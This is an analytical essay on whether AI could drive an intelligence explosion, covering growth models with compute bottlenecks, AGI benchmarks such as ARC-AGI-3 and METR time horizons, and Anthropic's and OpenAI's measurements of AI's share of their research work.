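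AI labour could increase a hundredfold without AI becoming more capable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the same budget would buy a hundred times as much AI labour after a little over three years. Because the increase would be gradual, growth would rise less steeply than in the example. The added labour would also be limited to work that the AI could already do.

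People often describe fast progress as a century of progress in a decade, which means technology advances ten times as quickly as before, on average, for ten years. The r = 0.7 example falls far short of that, even though growth starts out 25 times faster. In the first ten years after automation, A doubles about 19 times, which would have taken 19 years at the old rate. The initial speed-up is a poor guide to how much progress a decade will bring because, in a field that is already moving quickly, a burst of research soon makes the remaining problems much harder.

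At the other extreme, an r above 1 leads to infinite technology at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. This is not a realistic forecast. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems such growth normally slows long before the singularity and follows an S-shaped curve. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad for the view that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. It requires r to stay above 1 through repeated doublings, while the easiest improvements get used up. An r above 1 today would justify expecting acceleration for now, but it wouldn't establish how long the acceleration would last.

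### Bottlenecks

The examples so far assume that AI does all of the research. Suppose instead that AI does a share f of the work, s times faster than people did it, and people do the rest at the old speed. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes people 100 days. If AI does 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster, that part takes less than a day, but people still need ten days for the rest. The project takes 10.9 days, so it goes about nine times faster. Making the AI another ten times faster only cuts the total to 10.1 days. If the AI instead stays at a hundred times human speed but takes over nine of the ten remaining days' work, the project takes about two days, which is 50 times faster than people alone.

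This gives a reason for the progress definition to require that people contribute nothing. A system that does nine-tenths of research, however well, can't speed research up more than tenfold. Automating the last 1 per cent of the work removes a hundredfold limit on the speedup, whereas going from 50 to 51 per cent barely changes the limit. The last tasks to be automated therefore matter most, and jagged capabilities make it hard to guess how long automating them will take.

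*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a growth model in which better technology lets each unit of compute do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model assumes that research tasks are complements, so being very good at some of them can't fully make up for being slow at others. More research per unit of compute therefore isn't enough for long, and the share of human-only tasks also has to keep shrinking. The model deliberately leaves out the possibility that research runs short of compute for experiments.

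That possibility is the main objection to a rapid acceleration driven by software alone. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million brilliant AIs with nothing to run their experiments on might achieve little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research labour L and research compute K into a single quantity of effective effort, which takes the place of S:

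F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes. AIs could then make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully, or by learning from smaller ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and with a fixed stock of chips there is a limit to what extra labour can achieve. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).)

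Small differences in σ have large effects. The table shows what happens if compute stays fixed and labour and compute start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Effective effort after labour rises a hundredfold | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

At σ = 0.5 the calculation is identical to the speed-up formula, with compute in the role of the work that AI can't accelerate.

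Substitution also changes the condition for explosive growth. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning research gets easier as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

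One estimate of σ is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that responds by buying far more compute per employee is treating compute as a substitute for researchers. On this reading of the data, σ is 2.58, well above 1.

But the models under study were growing too. If a new method must be tested at close to the size of the best current model, the relevant measure is how many such experiments a company can afford, and each one has become more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is worthless without extra experiments.

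One dataset therefore supports two opposite conclusions, and it is too weak to decide between them. It has only 27 observations, one per company per year. The data also rest on the assumption, taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates nearly the reverse, with experiments taking about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. An error in this assumption would affect the estimate of −0.10 more than the other estimate, because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance.

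A further constraint comes from λ. A hundred AIs working side by side may all try the same obvious idea, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster avoids part of this problem because it can learn from one attempt before starting the next, but it still has to wait while its experiments run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites economist Phil Trammell's July 2026 report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If he is right, meeting the progress definition would not be enough to start an explosion straight away.

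Bottlenecks can also appear after an acceleration has begun. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of model training but not another. For example, if the total cost is the sum of the costs of two necessary processes and AI makes one of them nearly free, the other soon accounts for almost the whole cost, and progress stalls. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

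There is some evidence of this pattern. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human work continued to produce improvements. The experiment covered one task and one generation of agents. More capable agents would find more improvements, as a taller robot would reach more apples, so the result is better evidence of limits to running more copies of today's AIs than of limits to building more capable ones.

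### Estimates for AI research

The ratio r is easier to estimate than λ or β separately. When algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency tripled each year, based on data up to 2024. They assume research effort also tripled each year, because staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew slightly more than threefold. This puts r at about 1, which is the boundary.

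Whitfill and Wu report a similarly inconclusive result from earlier work by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who found that returns to research could be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

An r of 1 would be enough for constant growth if each doubling of efficiency doubled the research effort. That holds once AI does all the research and can be copied freely, but people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the feedback into steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

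r × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Past models gained about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. With r = 1, the condition is met if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to it made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive, progress would be accelerating by itself.

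The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the true gain was probably lower, because the fourfold figure is very likely too high and labour is only one input to research. They conclude that the feedback was not strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration over this period, though it seems to be getting stronger. The gain from the most recent points could also be much larger than the average.

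The conclusion depends heavily on r, and published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, under their assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Gain in research effort per index point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models only) | 0.8 | 18% |
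| 3 times (the authors' choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. That isn't a good reason to think acceleration has started, because research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort were growing tenfold a year, r would be back to 1. Still, the finding of "not yet" is only as reliable as the few rough growth rates it depends on.

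In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The companies hold much of the missing data, such as how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AIs.

### AI software and technology at large

These estimates cover only AI software, whereas the progress definition is about technology in general. Faster progress in software could be limited to a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The feedback can continue if only the narrow capabilities improve. AI could keep getting better at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as programming and mathematics, while improving only slowly at work where nobody can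 score the result. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, although they allow that a narrow system might discover a way of learning that works everywhere.

Software progress may also depend on hardware more than the basic model suggests. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts both chips and the efficiency of the algorithms running on them, grows about tenfold a year. Better algorithms contribute a factor of about three, and the rest comes from better chips and higher spending. If the stock of chips stopped growing, algorithms might not keep improving as fast, because many past improvements have helped mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms are useless until a company has enough compute to exploit them, so with a fixed stock of chips,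 capability stops rising however good the algorithms get. But they also suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and that an AI with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that suit small ones.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers what happens when the feedback extends beyond software. AI might also design better chips, and eventually run the factories that make them. These wider forms of feedback could start more gradually but still accelerate to very fast rates, even if software progress had levelled off. They relieve the shortage of compute, but building a factory takes much longer than rewriting a program.

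Economic growth can also ease a shortage of chips, because more capable AI earns money that companies can spend on more compute. Individual companies are already doing this, but building more of it also depends on public consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

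In most other fields, such as batteries, better technology does not directly create more researchers. But AI labour can still rise sharply from outside the field, and that may be enough for a lot of progress. Suppose battery technology has doubled every thirty years, λ is 0.7 and β is 1, and AI multiplies the research effort by a hundred and holds it there. The first decade then brings as much progress as about 83 years at the old rate. This is close to a century of progress in a decade, without any feedback from better batteries to more research. The slow field does better than the fast one in the earlier example because it goes through fewer doublings, so its problems don't get as much harder.

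But this calculation assumes that research effort consists entirely of thinking. If half of it is laboratory work that AI can't accelerate, and σ is 0.5, effective effort only doubles. The first decade then brings about 14 years of progress instead of 83, even though the AI is equally intelligent in both cases.

Some delays come after the research is finished. If a new drug takes three years to discover and seven to test in patients, instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to seven, making the process about 1.4 times as fast. Companies could test many more drugs at the same time if they had enough clinics and volunteers, so the number of new drugs might rise far more than the speed of developing each one. But parallel testing doesn't help when one discovery depends on the results of the last trial, and the progress definition is about technology that builds on itself.

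### Limits of the models

These models take automation as given. Whitfill and Wu, for instance, suppose that someone has invented an AI that can perfectly replace human AI researchers, and ask what follows. Their equations can't show when such an AI will exist, or whether an AI that matches people at most office work would be close to it. The models also treat research as a single activity that AI can do more or less of, so an AI that could only refine existing methods would at first look like a large increase in S.

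The measured values of λ, β and σ also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. These values may not hold for a workforce of AIs that think faster than people, share everything they learn and may have quite different weaknesses. The level of technology is also partly a matter of convention. Engineers can measure how much compute a model needs to reach a given score, but a doubling of medicine or materials science has no agreed meaning, so "a century of progress" in those fields can only be a rough comparison.

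A LessWrong commenter worried that readers of a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, would mistake its formal presentation for evidence that the forecast was well supported. The commenter accepted that crude estimates can be useful if their authors stress how crude they are. The criticism applies less to conditional results, such as the tenfold limit on an AI that does nine-tenths of the work, because these follow from their assumptions regardless of the data. It applies fully to any claim that r is 0.8 or 1.2, because these values lead to opposite futures and can't yet be distinguished from the data.

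## What tests of human-level performance show

Growth models assume that AI can automate research, but tests give some evidence of how close today's AI is to doing so. Researchers designed most of these tests around the human-level definition. That definition leaves some choices open, so the meaning of a high score depends on how researchers made those choices for each test.

### One score from ten abilities

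The most detailed attempt to measure human-level AI is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. It compares AI with a well-educated adult, meaning someone highly proficient in all the abilities tested, with or without a degree. The AI doesn't have to match the combined knowledge of all educated people, and specialist professional skills don't count.

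The test covers ten abilities worth ten points each, and a system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI. Each ability is divided into smaller parts. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
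| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the improvement came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. These abilities matter to a well-educated adult, but they contribute little to designing a better training method. Speech recognition is worth four points, while planning is worth one. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Someone who wanted to predict research ability would choose different weights.

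Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the score does not directly predict automation, and they leave the measurement of economic effects to others. A narrow product can earn billions, as the iPhone did, and a system with broad human abilities might lack the know-how for a particular job.

*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks that anyone can give a model by hand, rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for an AI company to inflate a score by training on the questions, especially if testers rephrase them. But two testers can reach different totals, and a new model has no score until somebody tests it. In August 2026 the paper's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models have replaced both, so the published totals don't show how the systems of 2026 would score.

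The zero for storing long-term memories, which reflects the lack of learning after training, may be the most important number in the table. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but thought this one needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja, one of the 33 authors, gave even odds that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028. That threshold is strict, because a system with less than half marks in any one ability can't reach 95.

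### What an average hides

Suppose two systems both score 90 on a test of ten abilities worth ten points each. One scores nine on every ability. The other scores ten on nine abilities and zero on storing long-term memories. Each then spends forty days trying to improve a battery, and each day's experiment depends on what went wrong in the earlier ones. The first system makes some mistakes but knows more every day, while the second does each day's work perfectly but forgets it by the next morning. Only the first is likely to make much progress, even though their scores are equal.

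The second system could keep notes, and today's models do something similar when they hold a long record of earlier work in their working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that compensates for a weakness. They think this workaround fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience, because the record takes a lot of computation to process and overloads the model's attention. They give a similar example, a system that scores 90 despite having amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

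Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the formula instead. The ordinary average is one member of a family of averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, they have the form

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down further. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the product of their scores. The first battery researcher still scores 90, but the second scores zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

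Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24 per cent, against an ordinary average that he gives as 58, and GPT-4 scores 7. This is fair evidence that the headline total depends on letting strengths offset weaknesses. The figure of 24 is less reliable, because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep it from cancelling all the other scores, and the result depends heavily on the number chosen. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 per cent with his choice, but would be about 39 if he had counted zeros as 1 per cent. He also points out that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning benchmark, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

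### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's researchers avoid averages in both of their proposals. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI by the share of skilled adults it can match. The lowest general level is "emerging". A "competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one at least the 90th, and an "exceptional" one at least the 99th. The highest level is superhuman. The comparison group for each task includes only people who have the skill, so an AI's English writing is compared with that of fluent writers.

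A system's level depends on how well it does "most" tasks, so brilliance or weakness at a few can't change it. An AI could therefore be a competent AGI without being any good at research. It would still have to be able to learn new skills, which Morris and colleagues treat as a prerequisite. They also count what a system can do in a demonstration, whether or not anyone uses it for real work.

The levels help in comparing other definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's Charter definition to "exceptional" AGI, two levels above the "competent" AGI that fits many older definitions. A company could therefore announce AGI under one of those older definitions while falling well short of the Charter's. But there is no standard set of tests for assigning the levels. Todd notes that even the paper's 2025 update rates AI as only "emerging" AGI.

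*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tests might work. It lists ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). An independent body would check the tasks and keep them secret. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions as the AI, whose score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it beat. The ten scores would form a profile that makes a missing ability easy to see.

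Burnell and colleagues have so far profiled only hypothetical systems, and they find large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social understanding. Even a complete set of tests would leave some doubt about whether an AI could do research. A system that beat 99 per cent of a sample of adults might still fall short of the people who move a technology forward, who may be rarer than one in a hundred. Burnell and colleagues want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from such a result. They also don't score creativity separately, partly because people disagree about the quality of anything entirely new. The progress definition has to include creativity, because an AI without human colleagues must judge for itself which new ideas are good.

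### Measuring in human working time

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* takes another approach, a time-limited scale called t-AGI that is based on how long tasks take a person. Novel scientific discoveries first appear on the scale at one month, along with founding a company and mastering a new field. A one-year AGI would beat experts at nearly everything, since people can usually divide longer projects into parts. Ngo also defines a (t, n)-AGI as one that beats any n people working together for time t, and he thinks of superintelligence as beating all eight billion people working together for a year.

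In 2023 Ngo thought existing AI systems were one-second AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He expected that by the end of 2025 AI would beat anyone at ten-minute computer tasks from a typical office job, but that the best people would still be better at scientific breakthroughs.

METR's time horizon also uses human working time, but measures something less demanding. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the length of task that an AI completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The latest usable reading, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, is "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

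METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so this reading doesn't show how far beyond 16 hours the model's horizon lies. The January figures also predate a March correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 16-hour horizon doesn't make a model a 16-hour AGI in Ngo's sense, because it only requires the model to finish half of METR's tasks of that length, not to beat the experts or succeed at most kinds of cognitive work.

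The value of a 50 per cent success rate depends on whether anyone can check the result. If tests can show whether a program works, an AI can make five independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent. But suppose a research project has twenty steps that must all be right, and nobody can detect a mistake until the end. At 50 per cent per step, the chance of success is about one in a million. At 95 per cent it is 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 82 per cent. Real researchers notice some of their errors along the way, so this calculation understates the chance of success. Even so, an AI could have a long horizon on checkable software tasks and still do poorly on long research projects.

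### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The argument over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 centred on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small two-dimensional games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize considers a system an AGI if it can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, so the score also depends on how many moves the player needs. About 500 members of the public provided the baseline, which is the median number of moves among those who completed each level.

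The best AI score at the benchmark's launch that March was 0.50 per cent, according to Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Some of the failure was due to the test's harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness erased the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

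ARC Prize therefore tested Astra in two ways. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning and summarise long games. ARC Prize's results, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, cover six settings for how much the model reasons, four of which are shown below.

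| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra needed hardly any extra reasoning when its memory was intact. In the standard harness, it did better with reasoning turned off than with reasoning set to low, perhaps because with reasoning off it put more of what it worked out into notes it could keep.

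Which of Astra's scores to quote depends on the comparison. For comparing models, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recommends Astra's 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8, since both come from the standard harness. Many news reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared 99.9 with 7.8, which credits the model with the effect of the adapter. For comparing Astra with people, the score with the adapter is more appropriate, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

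Using the adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels. That standard is demanding because the median for each level excludes people who gave up on it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games. People can solve every game, but an individual tester may fail some or take many moves. So even Astra's score of 62.7 per cent may be better than a typical person's, although it comes from a different set of games.

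A near-perfect score doesn't set Astra apart from every other model. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. Burnell and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They prefer to test a whole system, including its tools, and accept that a model will seem more intelligent with better software around it, as a person might with a calculator.

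### The "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era and suggested that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to "about this model", as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports. He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment. OpenAI's launch materials didn't formally claim that AGI had arrived, according to Business Standard.

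Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he was already calling the term unhelpful a year before. His podcast remark is hard to reconcile with the company's statement about Astra, because Astra can't have met the term if it has no useful meaning.

ARC Prize considers Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize had warned when the benchmark came out that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures adaptability to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence. He was confident that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and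 Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that a high score shows only that a system is good at that benchmark, and that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support a verdict.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, also disputed that Astra is AGI, according to *AGI has arrived*, a September 2026 article in the Spanish newspaper Expansión. In 2022 he defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Morris and colleagues list the five tests he proposed then, which include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Success at puzzle games would be only weak evidence of AGI by his standard.

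Results from other tests also make Astra look less like a turning point. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Astra scored 61 at launch, the same as Sol. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI also changed several figures after publishing them, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused it of rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improved. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI considered such last-minute changes routine but wanted companies to explain them. The revisions matter less than the lack of improvement on the index, which suggests that an enormous gain in learning new games did not bring a similar gain in general ability.

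Brockman's claim is hard to refute because he left the definition open. Under the "most tasks" rule, the games are too small a sample to settle the question. *A Definition of AGI* would require Astra to pass the memory test that GPT-5 failed completely. The adapter preserves what Astra has worked out during a game. That is a good substitute for lasting memory within the game, but it is no evidence that Astra could learn a job over several months.

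### From test scores to new technology

Low scores on human-level tests don't rule out discoveries. Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, yet OpenAI says it had already solved long-standing mathematical problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. If OpenAI is right, an AI can add to human knowledge while failing at games that ordinary people can solve. But mathematicians had already stated the conjecture and knew what would count as a proof. The progress definition also requires an AI to find problems worth solving, including problems nobody has stated yet.

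A commenter on Ngo's post explained why this might be a separate ability. While helping to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, the commenter spent a month or two developing concepts for thinking about that one device. After that, the effects of any design change were obvious within a second. Questions about the finished device would not test the ability to invent those concepts. The commenter accepted that AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person about a month, but thought that language models would still be unable to do a month of original research without new algorithms.

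Ngo agreed that not all one-month tasks would become possible for AI at once, but expected them to come closer together than people would otherwise suppose. The commenter's prediction dates from 2023 and may well turn out to be wrong, given how much models have improved at unfamiliar problems. The distinction still matters for interpreting test scores, because two tasks that take a person equally long may require very different amounts of new thinking, and a time horizon measured on tasks that need little of it won't show the difference.

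Astra's play includes some habits of research. When ARC Prize let it write its own programs, it built a model of the moving patrols in a maze game and another program that compared the model's predictions with what happened. Much of science consists of forming a theory, testing it and correcting it. The games leave out other parts of research, because their designers gave each one a goal and a solution, and a wrong guess wastes only a few moves, whereas a battery researcher may spend a year on an approach that could never have worked.

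*A Definition of AGI* distinguishes the two thresholds. It uses the name "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development by itself and produce markedly better AI, and it says such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A Recursive AI might miss nearly all 20 points for vision and hearing. An AI with all 100 points would match a well-educated adult, but it might not be able to run an AI laboratory, since most well-educated adults couldn't, although a very large number of copies might learn to.

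Under the progress definition, human-level tests are most useful for finding weaknesses. If an AI can't remember last week's experiments even with good supporting software, that is a specific reason to doubt that it can sustain a research programme alone. Passing every test would remove those reasons for doubt, but the system would still have to show that it can produce new technology without people. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation and self-improving AI. Until such tests exist, the research AI is already doing inside companies provides more direct evidence.

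## What has been measured of AI's part in research

AI can do most of the work in a laboratory without speeding up its research much. Suppose a project would take a researcher 100 days without AI. With AI agents, she finishes in 90 days and also gets 300 days' worth of small experiments, most of which she would never have bothered to do by hand. The agents have done about three-quarters of the work, but the project has gone only 11 per cent faster. If all her later projects also take 90 days, her research stays slightly faster than before but does not keep accelerating.

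Measurements of AI's part in research cover three quantities: the share of the work that AI does, how much AI speeds up that work, and how much the rate of technological improvement changes. The progress definition depends on the share, because it requires that people contribute nothing, including decisions about what to work on. The other two quantities matter for what happens next, but either could be large while people are still indispensable.

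### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype "R&D Automation Index". The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would notice a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

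Anthropic's AI, Claude, led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5, the only level that would satisfy the progress definition.

The jump from 1 to 26 per cent is less dramatic than it looks. If a lot of work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude's reliability would have moved much of it up to AL4. A similar jump could happen from AL4 to AL5, or the part of each task that humans still do could turn out to be the difficult part.

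Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, such as Slack messages and other documents, and acknowledges that its own models did the rating. A model might overestimate how much another model contributed. Written records may also overstate AI's contribution, because agents log nearly everything they do, whereas a researcher can abandon a bad idea without recording it. The index is self-reported for now, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company.

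OpenAI announced a related milestone in the same month, saying that by its own measurements it now has an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) uses this term for an AI that works under human direction but can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

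AI therefore did about 76 per cent of OpenAI's research work by running time, nearly three times the share that Claude led at Anthropic. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI is ahead. An agent that spends a day on the wrong problem adds as much running time as one that spends a day solving the right problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

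OpenAI's figures on human intervention are more directly relevant to the progress definition. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

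If exactly half of such tasks need no intervention, and the need for help on one task is independent of the need on the others, only about one in a thousand projects made up of ten consecutive tasks would be completed without intervention. This estimate may understate what agents can do, since some interventions are probably trivial and an agent might have succeeded without them. It may also overstate their ability, because the tasks came from people who had already decided what was worth doing. A reminder about a file name and an idea that rescued the project each count as one intervention.

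OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents produced more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. That small fraction isn't strong evidence by itself that agents do little of the planning, because planning takes few words even when people do it, and a one-sentence decision to drop a line of research can save a year of work. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

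OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune, this system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. It would come much closer to meeting the progress definition, although the company intends it to work under human supervision.
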